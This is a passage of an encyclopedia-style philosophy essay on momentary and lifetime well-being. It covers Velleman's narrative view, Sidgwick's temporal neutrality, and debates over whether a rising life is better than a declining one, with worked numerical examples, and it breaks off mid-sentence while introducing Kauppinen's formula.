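# Momentary and lifetime well-being: how time bears on what makes a life good

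## What it means to be well off at a moment and over a lifetime

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well things go for a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the phrase "good for" marks the idea. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but that doesn't settle whether it was good for the giver. Similarly, a useful or admirable life can go badly for the person living it.

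People judge how well off someone is over very different lengths of time. A woman can be doing well this afternoon in the middle of a wretched year, and that year can be part of a life that is good overall. Her momentary well-being is how well off she is this afternoon, and her lifetime well-being is how good her life as a whole is for her. Her periodic well-being is how well a period in between, such as a day, a month or a year, goes for her.

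Velleman (1991) argued in *Well-Being and Time* that we generally cannot work out how good a life is from the amount of momentary well-being in it. On his view, a week does not go well simply because its better days outweigh its worse ones, and the same is true of a life and its years. Adding up the good and bad does seem to explain some cases, such as a good year with a miserable March, where the other eleven months made up for it.

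Some philosophers doubt that we can judge both moments and whole lives to go well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument by Ben Bramble that only whole lives, not moments, can do so. Velleman concluded something like the reverse about cows, that they can fare well or ill only at particular moments and that those moments add up to nothing, "not even to zero". He assumed that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time and so cannot care which sequence of good and bad moments it gets. For adult human beings, though, most theorists accept both judgments and argue about how they are related.

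### What counts at a moment

To relate moments to lives, we first need an account of what makes a moment good for a person. Philosophers usually sort these accounts into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, how well off a person is at a given moment depends only on how pleasant or painful their experience is then.

Desire theorists hold that a person does well by getting what she wants. Economists took up this idea because choices reveal preferences, while pleasures are hard to measure and compare. The theory is awkward to apply to a moment, because people often want something at one time and get it at another. In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley offers a natural reply on desire theorists' behalf, which is that the benefit lasts as long as the person both wants the thing and has it.

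Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in their own right, not only because they bring pleasure or are desired. They judge how well off a person is at a moment by which of these goods the person has then, though Raibley notes that it is hard to measure a pleasure, a friendship and a piece of knowledge on one scale.

A climber is cold and frightened halfway up a rock face that she has wanted to climb for years. A hedonist rates the hour low. A desire theorist rates it higher, because the climber is doing what she most wants to do, and a list theorist may add something for the achievement. So far, all three have judged only the hour. Desire theorists have a special way to get from judging the hour to judging her life, because people have desires about their whole lives as well as about the next hour. The global version of the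 theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, gives desires about the shape and content of one's life some priority over the rest.

### Adding up a life

The "yes" answer to Velleman's question has an exact form. Let w(t) be a person's well-being at time t, with zero for a time that is neither good nor bad for her and negative numbers for bad times. On the additive view, the value V of her life for her is

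V = Σₜ w(t)

that is, the sum of her well-being at t over all the times t in her life. To make sense of the sum, someone has to cut time into pieces and put numbers on them. Fred Feldman, a hedonist and one of the best-known defenders of this approach, makes both assumptions openly, as Raibley reports. He takes time to divide into a series of tiny intervals with no overlaps and no gaps, and he takes happiness and unhappiness to come in measurable intensities that can offset each other.

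Suppose a woman lives for eighty years, and her average well-being per year in each successive twenty-year stretch is 3, 5, −1 and 4. On the additive view, her life is worth 20 × (3 + 5 − 1 + 4) = 220, whatever order the stretches come in. A life of sixty years at a steady 4 is worth 240, so it is the better life, although it is twenty years shorter.

A longer life can also make up for a lower level of well-being, with consequences that many people dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul waiting to be born that can choose between eighty years of very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life scores 10 a year, it totals 800. If the oyster's life scores 0.01 a year, it reaches the same total after 80,000 years and then exceeds it. The example is meant as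 an objection to simple hedonism, and some hedonists accept the result. But the result depends as much on adding up the years as on counting pleasure. A list theorist who gave the oyster any fixed yearly score above zero and summed the years would also have to rank a long enough oyster life above the human one.

The holistic view holds that such a sum is not enough, because how good a life is also depends on how its parts are ordered or connected. One can reject the sum without being a holist. Someone who ranked lives by their average would score the eighty-year life at 2.75 and the sixty-year life at 4, but would still ignore order. Velleman allowed that the value of a life could match the sum of its moments by accident. He also conceded that the two would match in a life with almost no story to it, such as that of someone whom others keep semiconscious and inactive from birth to death.

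It also doesn't matter to the dispute whether the value of the whole life or the value of each year is settled first. A philosopher might start with the whole life and then assign each year a share of its value. Velleman still counted this as additive, because the shares must sum to the total, and he rejected it along with the ordinary method of adding up the years.

Holists disagree about where the extra value comes in. Velleman held that later events can change what a day contributes to a life without changing how well off the person was that day. Other holists let connections between times change the scores of individual moments. Raibley points out that they can then add up those scores to get the value of the life. So a philosopher can believe that narrative matters a great deal and still treat lifetime well-being as a sum. Whether two writers really disagree often depends on what each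 has already included in the momentary score, w(t).

### Two things that temporal neutrality can mean

Temporal neutrality is the principle that the timing of a good or bad thing makes no difference in itself to how much it counts. "Counts" can mean two things here. If it means contributing to the value of a life, the principle is that a life is neither better nor worse for having its good times early or late. If it means how much someone cares about the thing, the principle is that a rational person, choosing now, cares equally about all the parts of her life.

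The order of events in a life is easy to confuse with whether they are past, present or future. Success at thirty comes earlier in a life than success at sixty, whatever the date. But a person always cares about events from the standpoint of a particular day, and as the days go by, distant events become near and then past. Velleman similarly distinguished a preference for late goods over early ones, which a person could keep unchanged all her life, from a preference for future goods over past ones, which leads her to judge the same event differently once it is over.

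Brink, in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), showed that someone can accept the claim about concern and reject the claim about value. A man who believes that an improving life is better, other things equal, than a declining one might arrange to have his hardest years first. He cares equally about all of his life and thinks this arrangement makes the whole go best. Brink compares him to a parent of two children, one of them disabled, who spends more on that child out of equal concern for both. The opposite combination is also possible. A woman may agree that her life is worth the sum of its moments, know that waiting would give her a larger sum, and still insist that it is reasonable for her to care more about this week than about a week ten years from now.

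The classic statement of the principle comes from the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". By "as such" he meant that we should not care more about one moment than another merely because it comes sooner or later. He allowed that a present good may deserve more weight because it is more certain, and that a week ten years off may matter more than this one if the person will by then have greater means or capacity for happiness. Although Sidgwick was a hedonist, he thought the principle holds for any account of a person's good on which that good is "a mathematical whole" whose parts fall at different moments of a lifetime.

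That last condition makes the two claims harder to tell apart. If a person's good is a quantity made up of parts in this way, the order of the parts can hardly matter, and equal concern for all times seems to follow from simple addition. Velleman accordingly held that anyone who thinks equal momentary goods can add unequally to a life disagrees with Sidgwick. Brink reads the principle more generously, so that timing matters only insofar as it affects the value of the life. His reading has the advantage of keeping the questions separate, but it makes the principle less informative, since a person who accepts it still can't tell from it whether to put the good years first or last.

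### From Solon to Sidgwick

The disagreement is older than this vocabulary. Herodotus, in the *Histories*, tells how the Athenian statesman Solon visited Croesus, the very rich king of Lydia, and offended him by ranking private citizens above him in happiness. Solon calculated that a life of seventy years contains 26,250 days and said that no two of them bring the same things. Until a man has ended his life well, he argued, we should call him fortunate but not yet happy. Croesus sent Solon away and thought him a great fool for ignoring the present good.

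Solon may only have meant that we can't add up the good and bad in a life until it is over. An additive theorist can agree with that, but the sum would not justify much caution about a man who was already old and had prospered all his life. If every day but the last thirty had been equally good, each of those thirty would have to be nearly nine hundred times as bad as an ordinary day was good to cancel the rest. Solon seems to have thought that a bad end could do more damage than the sum allows, and Velleman, who saw some wisdom in Solon's refusal, took it in this stronger sense. The text supports either reading, since Solon asks both for a great many good things kept to the end and for a good end.

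The Cyrenaics defended Croesus's impatience. Their Greek philosophical school began with Aristippus of Cyrene, an associate of Socrates, and got its standard doctrine from his grandson in the fourth century BCE. They held that the goal of action is the particular pleasure. According to Diogenes Laertius, they taught that happiness is the sum of all particular pleasures, including past and future ones, and is worth wanting only for the sake of those pleasures. They therefore accepted the additive view of a happy life without making such a life their aim.

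Hedonism does not explain why the Cyrenaics pursued present pleasure with little concern for the future. O'Keefe (2002), in *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern*, points out that someone who wants pleasure would naturally take the approach Socrates describes in Plato's *Protagoras*. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, as near objects do, and a sensible person learns to measure them and correct for the illusion. Some scholars have supposed that the Cyrenaics did not believe in a self that lasts through time, and so thought that tomorrow's pleasure would belong to somebody else. O'Keefe finds no direct evidence for this. He suggests that they may have thought heedless enjoyment of the present was the best route to a pleasant life, or that a person's good depends on what she wants now and changes when her wants do. He leans towards the second explanation but admits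 that the surviving texts are too thin to settle the question.

Aristippus himself may have meant something milder. A later author credits him with the saying "Only the present is ours", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics* treats it as advice for keeping cheerful, because the past is gone and the future is uncertain. Sidgwick would have accepted uncertainty about the future as a reason to favor the present.

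Sidgwick was also answering a more recent opponent, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who had counted nearness among the features that give a pleasure its weight. Sidgwick objected that nearness should matter only where it makes the pleasure more certain. His view largely prevailed, even with John Rawls, who rejected his utilitarianism. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* describes the requirement of equal concern as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians. The agreement is looser than this suggests, because the principle is not always stated with the same scope. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) wrote that self-interest requires equal weight for all the parts of our *future*, whereas Sidgwick's wording covers the whole of conscious life. The principle also still has critics, including Samuel Scheffler in *One Life to Lead*.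 One defence of it, in Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025), keeps neutrality for judgments about what is best for society but concedes that it may not bind a person's own choices.

Three questions remain open, and they recur in particular cases. Does the order of the good and bad times in a life, or the connection between them, affect how good the life is? Should what a person cares about now depend on how far off a good or bad thing is, or on whether it is already over? And when what a person wants for herself changes, do her past, present or future desires set the standard?

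## Two lives with the same good and bad times in opposite order

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman begins his argument against measuring how good a life is by adding up its moments by imagining two lives. One person has a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and setbacks as a young adult, then succeeds in middle age and retires in peace. The other has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then a string of disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life is matched by an equally good or bad moment in the other, so the retirement in the improving life is exactly as good as the childhood in the declining one, and the totals are equal. Velleman still expects most people to think that the improving life is better. This reaction supports the "shape of a life" hypothesis that the order of good and bad times can itself affect how good a life is, usually with improvement better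 than decline.

Velleman's argument does not depend on everyone sharing the reaction. Some people may prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of unbroken contentment with the same total, and the economist Amartya Sen has favored spreading well-being equally over a life. Velleman objects that the additive view allows no reason for any of these preferences, because the totals are the same.

Michael Slote published a similar pair of cases in 1982. One politician spends his early career out of power, wins office late, does a great deal of good and dies in office at a decent old age. Another wins the same office young and also does much good, but loses power while still young and never regains it. Slote thought our immediate reaction would be to call the first man more fortunate.

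Larry Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, suggests that some objections to adding up well-being across different people also apply within a single life. In a later passage, which Dorsey (2015) quotes in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Temkin compares two lives, each divided into five twenty-year periods. In the rising life, the person's level of well-being is 10, then 30, 50, 70 and 90. In the declining life, the levels are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, so both lives total 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, it would total 252, and anyone who judges lives only by their total well-being would have to call it the better life.

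### What a sum requires

Anyone who values a life by adding up its periods assumes what the philosopher John Broome calls separability of times. In *The value of living longer*, he says this requires that we can value what happens at one time without knowing what happens at other times, and that these separate values together determine the value of the whole. He states the condition there for the population of a country. In *Weighing Lives*, according to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also holds that a person's lifetime well-being is the sum of her well-being at different times.

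For a single life, separability means that the ranking of two ways some periods could go doesn't depend on how well the other periods go. Suppose a woman's last two periods could be 60 then 80, or 80 then 60. If she started with 10, 20 and 40, we might prefer 60 then 80, because her life would keep improving. If she started with 100, 100 and 100, we might prefer 80 then 60, because the decline would be gradual. Those preferences aren't crazy, but we can't reproduce both by scoring each period separately and adding the scores, because 60 then 80 would have to score both higher and lower than 80 then 60.

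Separability still falls short of the plain sum. If every group of periods passes this test, then under some mild technical conditions we can write the value of a five-period life as

V = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + f₃(w₃) + f₄(w₄) + f₅(w₅)

where w₁ is the level of well-being in the first period and f₁ is the rule that turns this level into a contribution to the life. To get from here to the plain sum, we have to use the same rule for every period, which is temporal neutrality about value. We also have to let each extra point count equally, however well off the person already is. A critic of the plain sum can therefore keep separability and give up only neutrality.

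A theorist can easily make the sum fit any counterexample by adjusting the values of the periods. If she thinks the rising life deserves 20 extra points, for instance, she can add 4 to each of its periods. Broome calls this dispersing a value. He objects that it doesn't help unless we can show that the person really is better off at each of those times, because otherwise we have to know the value of the whole life before we can divide it among them.

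Broome's own example of a value that he thinks we cannot disperse is length of life. *Population, separability, and discounting* compares two worlds that each have two people alive at every moment, all equally well off, but people live longer in one of the worlds. The worlds are the same at each moment, yet most of us think it better for people to live longer. This counts against adding up a whole population's well-being time by time, but not against adding within one life, where extra good years do raise the total.

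In *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, Campbell (2015) distinguishes two meanings of "shape". He argues that shape in one sense can be good or bad for us at particular moments, while shape in the other sense cannot be good or bad for us at all. So he denies that the shape of a life has a value that belongs to no particular time.

### Side effects of decline, and the wish to improve

Dorsey distinguishes five explanations of the preference for improvement. The least ambitious is that decline usually has bad side effects, since people whose lives have got worse tend to grieve for what they had. Hersch and Weltman report in *It's Not the Slope that Matters* that Fred Feldman's defense of hedonism relies on this explanation. If the two people notice the direction of their lives, any pleasure or pain this gives them belongs in the totals, which are then probably no longer equal. If they don't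 notice, it is hard to see how the direction made any difference to them. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), discussing Christine Vitrano's defense of hedonism, describes much the same position, that an upward path may be better for someone who prefers one, because of its effect on her pleasure and pain, but that the shape of a life doesn't otherwise matter.

Feldman's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a man notices his decline and minds it a good deal, but has enough other pleasures to keep his total pleasure equal to that of the improving life. Velleman's description allows this. A hedonist can still rank the lives equal, but must then explain why so many people don't. Feldman's explanation is that they are confused. Perhaps they mistake their own pleasure in contemplating an improving life for the pleasure of living it, or mistake a life that is good for the world for one that is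 good for the person living it.

Dorsey tests the side-effects explanation with a case that has no side effects. He considers O. J. Simpson, the American football star who lost his reputation after a murder trial and later went to prison. He compares him with an invented mirror image, J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison young and ends up as a celebrated basketball coach and broadcaster. Dorsey supposes that Simpson hates being in jail but is not at all pained that he used to be better off. He still thinks Nospmis's life has something good in it that Simpson's lacks.

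A desire theorist might say instead that people want their lives to improve, so an improving life is better for them because it gives them what they want. Dorsey removes this desire from the example too. In his version, Nospmis wanted to get out of prison and to coach well, but neither she nor Simpson ever formed a desire about the overall direction of their lives. He thinks the turnaround and the downfall would still matter. A desire theorist can reply that we are then the ones who want their lives to improve, not them. Both explanations cover many actual lives, since most people whose lives get worse mind the decline. How much it matters that they don't cover Dorsey's altered cases depends on how far we trust our reactions to people so unlike ourselves.

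### Extra weight for later goods

Slote's explanation of his own example was a sheer preference for goods that come later. To see how this works, give Temkin's five periods weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2:

Rising life: 0.8 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 + 1.0 × 50 + 1.1 × 70 + 1.2 × 90 = 270

Declining life: 0.8 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 + 1.0 × 50 + 1.1 × 30 + 1.2 × 10 = 230

The rising life now scores 40 higher. But each point in the first period is still worth 0.8, so adding 50 points to the declining life's first period, from 90 to 140, would bring both lives to 270. With anything above 140, the declining life is better.

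Velleman thinks some turns in a life may be bad in a way that no amount of momentary well-being before or after them can offset. If a downward life were worse only because later periods count for more, enough childhood happiness would make up for any disaster in midlife. He also appeals to how we read biographies. After a few chapters we know how the subject's first fifteen years went, but we don't count those years as a gain or loss already added to the total for his life.

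The point about biographies is weaker than it looks. Suppose a life has five periods, and none can go above 100 or below −100. After a first period at 90, the plain total can still end anywhere from −310 to 490. After a first period at 10, it can end anywhere from −390 to 410. These ranges overlap almost completely, so even a reader who believed in the plain sum would finish the early chapters with the total still largely undecided. Some cases also point the other way. The philosopher Connie Rosati pointed out to Velleman that people sometimes regret starting late on a career or a relationship, as if the delay were a permanent loss. He answered that they regret the delay to a particular project, not how well off they were when young.

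His claim that no happy childhood could make up for certain disasters is easy to believe of some lives. It gets harder to believe as we imagine more good years and a shorter disaster, and he doesn't say at what point it stops being true.

Velleman has a better argument that lateness is not what people care about. He imagines one of Slote's politicians knowing nothing about his own life, not even his present age, and choosing whether to have ten years of political success in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the man would be indifferent, and would have a clear preference only if we added that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise and the earlier one just before a fall.

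Slote also gave special weight to the prime of life, and Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, treats this as Slote's main explanation. But this weighting favors Temkin's rising life over the declining one only if the prime comes late. If the weights peak exactly in the middle, say at 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, both lives score 240, because weights that are the same forwards and backwards give mirror-image lives the same total.

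### Loss as something bad in itself

Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm think that decline is bad for a person in its own right. In an example of Glasgow's that Dorsey quotes, a woman named Dora loses someone she loves. The loss and the many sad moments that follow are bad for her, but Glasgow thinks the large drop in her well-being is a further misfortune. Rises in well-being are likewise good for her in themselves. Kamm holds that improvement is better than decline even when the good times redeem the bad to the same extent in both lives. One reason she considers is that decline within a life shows how vulnerable the good things in it are, whereas someone whose life ends at its best loses them only through death.

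The simplest way to put this into numbers is to let each rise add some fraction k of its size to the value of the life, and each fall subtract the same fraction. The steps in between then cancel out. Going from 10 to 30 and from 30 to 50 gives the same bonus as going straight from 10 to 50. So the value of a five-period life is

V = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅) + k(w₅ − w₁)

If k is 0.1, the rising life is worth 258 and the declining life 242. The gains and losses along the way cancel out, so the effect is to give some extra weight to the last period and take some away from the first. They don't cancel out if we think that falls do more harm than equal rises do good. In that case, how much a splendid middle period adds depends on the level of well-being before and after it, so times are not separable.

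Dorsey objects with an example of two weekends. In the lost weekend, he has a great time watching football with a friend on Friday night but drinks too much, then feels awful on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. In the found weekend, he drinks too much on Thursday, feels awful on Friday and slightly better on Saturday, and has a great time watching football on Sunday. The highs and lows from Friday to Sunday are the same in both cases. Dorsey finds it hard to believe that the found weekend is better just because the good day came last. But if falls are bad in themselves, the found weekend has to be better, and the same seems to follow if later goods always count for more. He allows that Slote's view might avoid the objection, because Friday and Sunday belong to the same stage of life.

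To the objection that a weekend is too short for its shape to matter, Dorsey replies by imagining a person who exists only from Friday to Sunday, so that the shape of the weekend is the shape of a life. Glasgow simply accepts that the found weekend is better.

This is consistent of him, but it has worse consequences than it first seems to. In Temkin's example, k is 0.1, meaning a tenth of a twenty-year period, so a rise of one point is worth as much as having one extra point for two years. If a lost weekend goes from 10 on Friday to −4 on Sunday, then at the same rate the fall is as bad as being 14 points worse off for two years, which far outweighs anything else that happened over those three days. If we reduce k enough to get a sensible verdict on the weekend, shape hardly makes a difference to a life of a hundred years. (Within a longer life the ups and downs of one weekend mostly cancel,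 so the problem concerns the weekend taken by itself.) A defender could let the rate depend on the length of the stretch, or on how long the person had enjoyed what she lost. But then how bad a loss is no longer depends only on its size.

Dorsey adds cases about whole lives. Two people spend their lives attached to machines that give them bare sensory pleasure, which increases twice a year for one of them and decreases twice a year for the other. He can't see how it could matter who gets which machine. He also compares Jack McKeon, who managed a baseball team to a World Series title in his seventies, with John Riggins, a football star whose career peaked at thirty-three. He sees no reason to favor McKeon's life because its high point came later. Dorsey prefers the fifth explanation, that a life that gets better over time is usually a sign of valuable relations between events, such as effort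 that later paid off.

Fletcher doubts that this is a complete explanation. He considers children with conditions that will kill them very young. Such a child has no long projects to complete and will never reach her prime, yet it seems better for her if her short life gets better than if it gets worse. This seems to support Glasgow and Kamm. But Fletcher also points out that one can make a life improve over time by making its beginning worse. He imagines a parent whose child will have a pretty good adulthood either way. The parent moves from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town to make the childhood slightly worse, so that the child's life will get better. Fletcher thinks the parent has no reason to do this, not even a weak one that other considerations outweigh.

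Glasgow has suggested that the value of a slope may always be smaller than the well-being one would have to give up to get it. In the formula this is true whenever k is less than 1, because taking a point away from the first period subtracts 1 from the total and raises the slope's value by only k. Fletcher finds this coherent but ad hoc, since it requires the two values to be related in such a convenient way.

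Fletcher himself proposes that how well off someone is at the very end of life counts for more than how well off she is at any other point. On this view, making her childhood worse would not improve her life, because the life's value does not depend on how much better its end is than its beginning. To support the proposal, he compares two vets. One gives dogs a painful vaccination, which they forget at once, and a painless death, while the other gives a painless vaccination and a painful death. Fletcher thinks an owner has some reason to choose the painless death, even though a painful one has no aftereffects. Others may suspect that we favor the painless death because endings stay with the people who remember them, an effect psychologists have studied in patients who undergo painful procedures.

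If we give the last of Temkin's periods a weight of 1.2 and leave the others at 1, we can set Fletcher's proposal beside the rest:

| How we value the life | Rising life | Declining life | Level of the declining life's first period that would make the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 250 | 250 | 90 |
| Weights from 0.8 to 1.2 | 270 | 230 | 140 |
| Each rise adds, and each fall subtracts, a tenth of its size | 258 | 242 | about 108 |
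| Last period weighs a fifth more | 268 | 252 | 106 |

The weights are arbitrary, but under every rule here a happier childhood can make up for the decline. Velleman's objection to Slote therefore also applies to Fletcher, and to Glasgow and Kamm on the simple version of their view.

### The two Benjamin Buttons

Hersch and Weltman think we can explain the preference for rising lives without supposing that a life's shape has any value. They borrow Benjamin Button from F. Scott Fitzgerald's story about a man who is born old and grows younger until he dies as an infant. Their Forwards Button ages normally and gets 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button goes through the same stages in reverse, with the same well-being in each, so both lives total 52. The fantasy makes a good declining life easier to picture,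 because Backwards Button can begin life as a great, elderly actor, which no ordinary baby could be, and gradually lose interest in acting.

They agree that Backwards Button has good reason to envy his counterpart, because at any moment it is better to have the best of one's possible futures ahead. If his prospects improved halfway through, his life would be shaped like a V, and he should welcome that even though a V is not an upward slope. People also like to have bad things behind them, but this preference is about past and future rather than the shape of the whole life.

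The third reason is that everyone wants as good a life as possible. Suppose that after two stages Backwards Button could swap the rest of his life for the rest of Forwards Button's. His total would be 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 80. Forwards Button, making the opposite swap, would get 2 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 24. Moving onto the upward path partway through always raises the total and leaving it never does, so the plain sum is enough to explain why people would want to be on it. Hersch and Weltman conclude that we can sensibly want an upward path from here on without thinking that a whole life is better because it went up.

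Hersch and Weltman also have two arguments against Glasgow. One is that missing out on something is as bad as losing it. Someone who fails to get her dream job has plenty to regret, even if her well-being never drops, and Forwards Button misses exactly as much at the start as Backwards Button loses by the end. But many people feel that losing something is worse than never having had it, and Hersch and Weltman would need to show that this feeling rests on a mistake or on side effects.

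In the other argument, a genie offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange for a happy person to refuse because the change would flatten the slope of her life, but Glasgow can agree that she should accept. If we raise the first period of Temkin's rising life from 10 to 90, the overall rise disappears, but the life's score under the formula, with k at 0.1, still increases from 258 to 330. The example shows that shape matters much less than well-being, which Glasgow already grants.

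How much the main argument explains depends on whether we compare lives from partway through or after they have ended. The three reasons apply to someone in the middle of a life, with a future still ahead, but Velleman asks about two finished lives seen from outside. His readers may well slip into imagining themselves partway through, and if so, their preference is poor evidence about which life is better as a whole.

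Hersch and Weltman reply to the view from outside by imagining a storyteller who describes Button's life but has forgotten which Button it was. We could still say a good deal about how well his life went. They also mention the narrator of Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", who knows her path will end in tragedy and accepts it for the sake of the good that comes before. These examples make it believable that a sensible person could ignore order, but they don't show that caring about order is a mistake.

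The debunking argument seriously weakens the claim that an upward slope is good in itself. That claim rested mostly on reactions to pairs like Velleman's, in which the rising life also has a better future at every point and a better ending. When Dorsey removes most of these other advantages, as he does with the pleasure machines, the intuition in favor of the upward slope is weak. Fletcher's example of the dying children fits his view about endings as well as it fits Glasgow's view about gains.

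However, the Buttons' lives don't establish that a life's value is just the sum of its momentary well-being. Backwards Button's last stage is worth 2 units, which is dull but not dreadful, whereas Velleman's declining life ends in misery, so the Buttons' lives are only a weak test of whether endings matter. They don't test Velleman's further claim that winning office after years of struggle does more for a life than winning the lottery after the same years, even if the two leave the man equally well off from day to day. Those two lives rise by the same amount at the same time, so testing his claim requires comparing lives in which the good and bad times come in the same order and only the connection between them differs.

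## A troubled marriage that is saved and one that is replaced

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman imagines two lives that each contain ten years of troubled marriage and then a long stretch of happy marriage. Suppose the same woman could live either one. In the first, she divorces and soon marries happily again. In the second, she and her husband work through their troubles and end up happy together. The bad years are equally bad in both lives, the good years are equally good, and they come in the same order. But she regards the first ten years as a dead loss if she remarries and as the foundation of her happiness if she stays. Velleman thinks her life may well be better if the first marriage survives, even if no single day is better.

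He thinks her life would have been better if the failed marriage had taught her how to make the next one succeed than if it had taught her nothing, so he isn't claiming that a divorce always spoils a life. His judgment depends on the narrative relation between the bad years and the good ones, a link through which one event gives meaning to another.

His other main example is learning from misfortune. Suppose one man falls gravely ill and learns something from the experience, while another has the same illness and then learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. If a life were worth the sum of its moments, both lessons would add the same amount, and someone whose friends urged him to learn from a tragedy could sensibly reply that he would rather read a book. Velleman argues that some simpler explanations don't account for why this reply seems to miss the point. We can't only want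 to avoid repeating our mistakes, because we also value learning from freak accidents and from mistakes we will never have the chance to repeat. Nor can we only want peace of mind, because forgetting the misfortune would do just as well.

Calling the illness valuable as a means to the lesson doesn't help either, because a means adds no value beyond that of its end. If it did, we ought to pursue every goal by the most roundabout route. Velleman concludes that the lesson changes what the illness means in the man's life and redeems the loss, which reading the encyclopedia only offsets. The illness was equally bad for him at the time in both cases.

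### Why no formula would work

The argument starts from the claim that a person's well-being at a moment depends only on the facts of that moment. How much an event contributes to her life also depends on its meaning, which depends on what comes before and after it. Two lives can therefore have the same level of well-being in each year and still differ in value.

This rules out much more than simple addition. Score each of the ten troubled years at −2 and each of thirty happy years at 5, so that both lives total 130. Now take any rule F that turns a list of forty yearly scores into the value of a life:

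V = F(w₁, w₂, …, w₄₀)

The two lives have the same list of scores, so F has to give them the same value, whether it adds the scores, gives extra weight to later years or rewards improvement. The philosophers John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter also reject the plain sum, but they hold that two people with the same well-being at every time must have equally good lives, a claim Velleman rejects.

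The example depends on our imagining that the two lives are equally good day by day, which is difficult. A couple who have come through ten hard years probably know each other better than newlyweds do, which would make their later days happier. Readers may also disapprove of divorce or feel sorry for the husband, though neither reaction affects how good the woman's life is for her. The encyclopedia example is harder to explain away, because we can suppose that the two lessons are equally useful and still feel that the man who learned from his illness gained something more.

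A desire theorist might say that the woman wanted her first marriage to succeed, so she gets what she wanted only if it does. Velleman answers by supposing that she also had an equally strong desire to start again with someone else, but never acted on it during the ten years. Each ending then fulfills one desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which her efforts pay off, and concludes that fulfilling a desire matters more when one has struggled for it. Peter Railton suggested that Velleman was relying on another desire, for a life in which one's efforts are rewarded. Velleman replied that such a life would be better whether or not the woman had that desire.

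If success redeems earlier effort, the ten years she has already spent on her marriage give her a reason to keep trying. Economists usually call this reasoning the sunk-cost fallacy, since she can't get the years back whatever she does. Velleman can answer that she can still change what those years amount to. That seems right up to a point, but the reason may then get stronger with every bad year, so a sensible version of the view must let poor prospects outweigh it.

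### Two kinds of self-interest

Velleman argues that the saved marriage can be better for the woman even if it gives her no better days, because she has two kinds of interests, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life, and neither reduces to the other.

He compares this with how the values of foods combine. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce separately. We often ignore such interactions on purpose. When we judge how well off a man is financially, we leave out how his wealth interacts with his health and his mood, so we can't add up his financial, physical and emotional well-being to find out how he is doing overall. Similarly, when we judge how someone is doing at a moment, we leave out how that moment interacts with the rest of her life.

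Overall well-being overrules financial well-being, but Velleman denies that the judgment about a whole life should always overrule the judgment about a moment in the same way. He argues that a person can't stop living one moment at a time, as she can stop looking at things financially. What is good for her now really is good for her, even if it doesn't make her life as a whole better.

This leads Velleman to suggest that imprudent people may care too much about momentary goods in general, however distant. Philosophers have usually thought that they care too much about goods that are close in time. Imagine a man who changes career every three years, each time choosing the job he expects to give him the most enjoyment between then and retirement. He gives near and distant enjoyment equal weight, but on Velleman's account he may be imprudent if he ends up spending his working life starting over.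 Someone who takes a smaller good now over a larger one later may be prudent if her life as a whole is better for it.

Velleman also uses the idea to explain why people take such care over middle age, without assuming, as Slote did, that those years count for more. Almost any childhood could begin a good life, but by middle age a person has a particular past, and only a few ways of continuing from it may make a good life.

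Velleman applies the same idea to death. He thinks deciding when to die is more like deciding how to end a story than like judging whether a patient's remaining days would be good or bad on balance, which is what doctors and families often ask. A patient may reasonably be willing to die with some good weeks still ahead, or want to go on living through hardship, depending on which makes the better ending. Velleman doesn't say how to weigh a better ending against the good weeks lost, and there may be no way to do it, since he thinks some goods of a whole life can't be traded for momentary ones.

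His claim that a cow's good moments add up to nothing depends on the principle that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks even the capacity to care about it. On his account, a cow can't care about sequences of moments, so any rule for combining them, even the rule that two good moments are worth twice as much as one, would reflect our point of view and not the cow's. It follows that death doesn't harm a cow. Being dead doesn't make the cow badly off at any time, and the cow has no lifetime good for an early death to reduce. A person can care about what sort of life she has, so death can harm her.

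If one sequence of moments can't be better for a cow than another, it also follows that an hour of pain is no worse for the cow than a minute of pain, which is harder to accept. Velleman could reply that the hour contains more moments at which the cow is badly off, and that we have a reason to prevent each of them. But a longer happy life also contains more moments at which the cow is well off, so it is hard to see why we have no reason, for the cow's sake, to let it live.

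### Which connections matter

Velleman doesn't say in general what makes one life story better than another. Dorsey proposes that the valuable connections between events are those that tie them into a long-term project. For example, taking up tennis, practicing, entering tournaments and winning are all parts of the project of becoming a great player, and the practice means more if the project succeeds. Dorsey also quotes Antti Kauppinen, who holds that meaningfulness lies in such connections and is valuable in itself. Velleman holds instead that the connections change how much other things contribute to a good life.

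Kauppinen has even offered a formula. As Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, report it, an event's narrative value is

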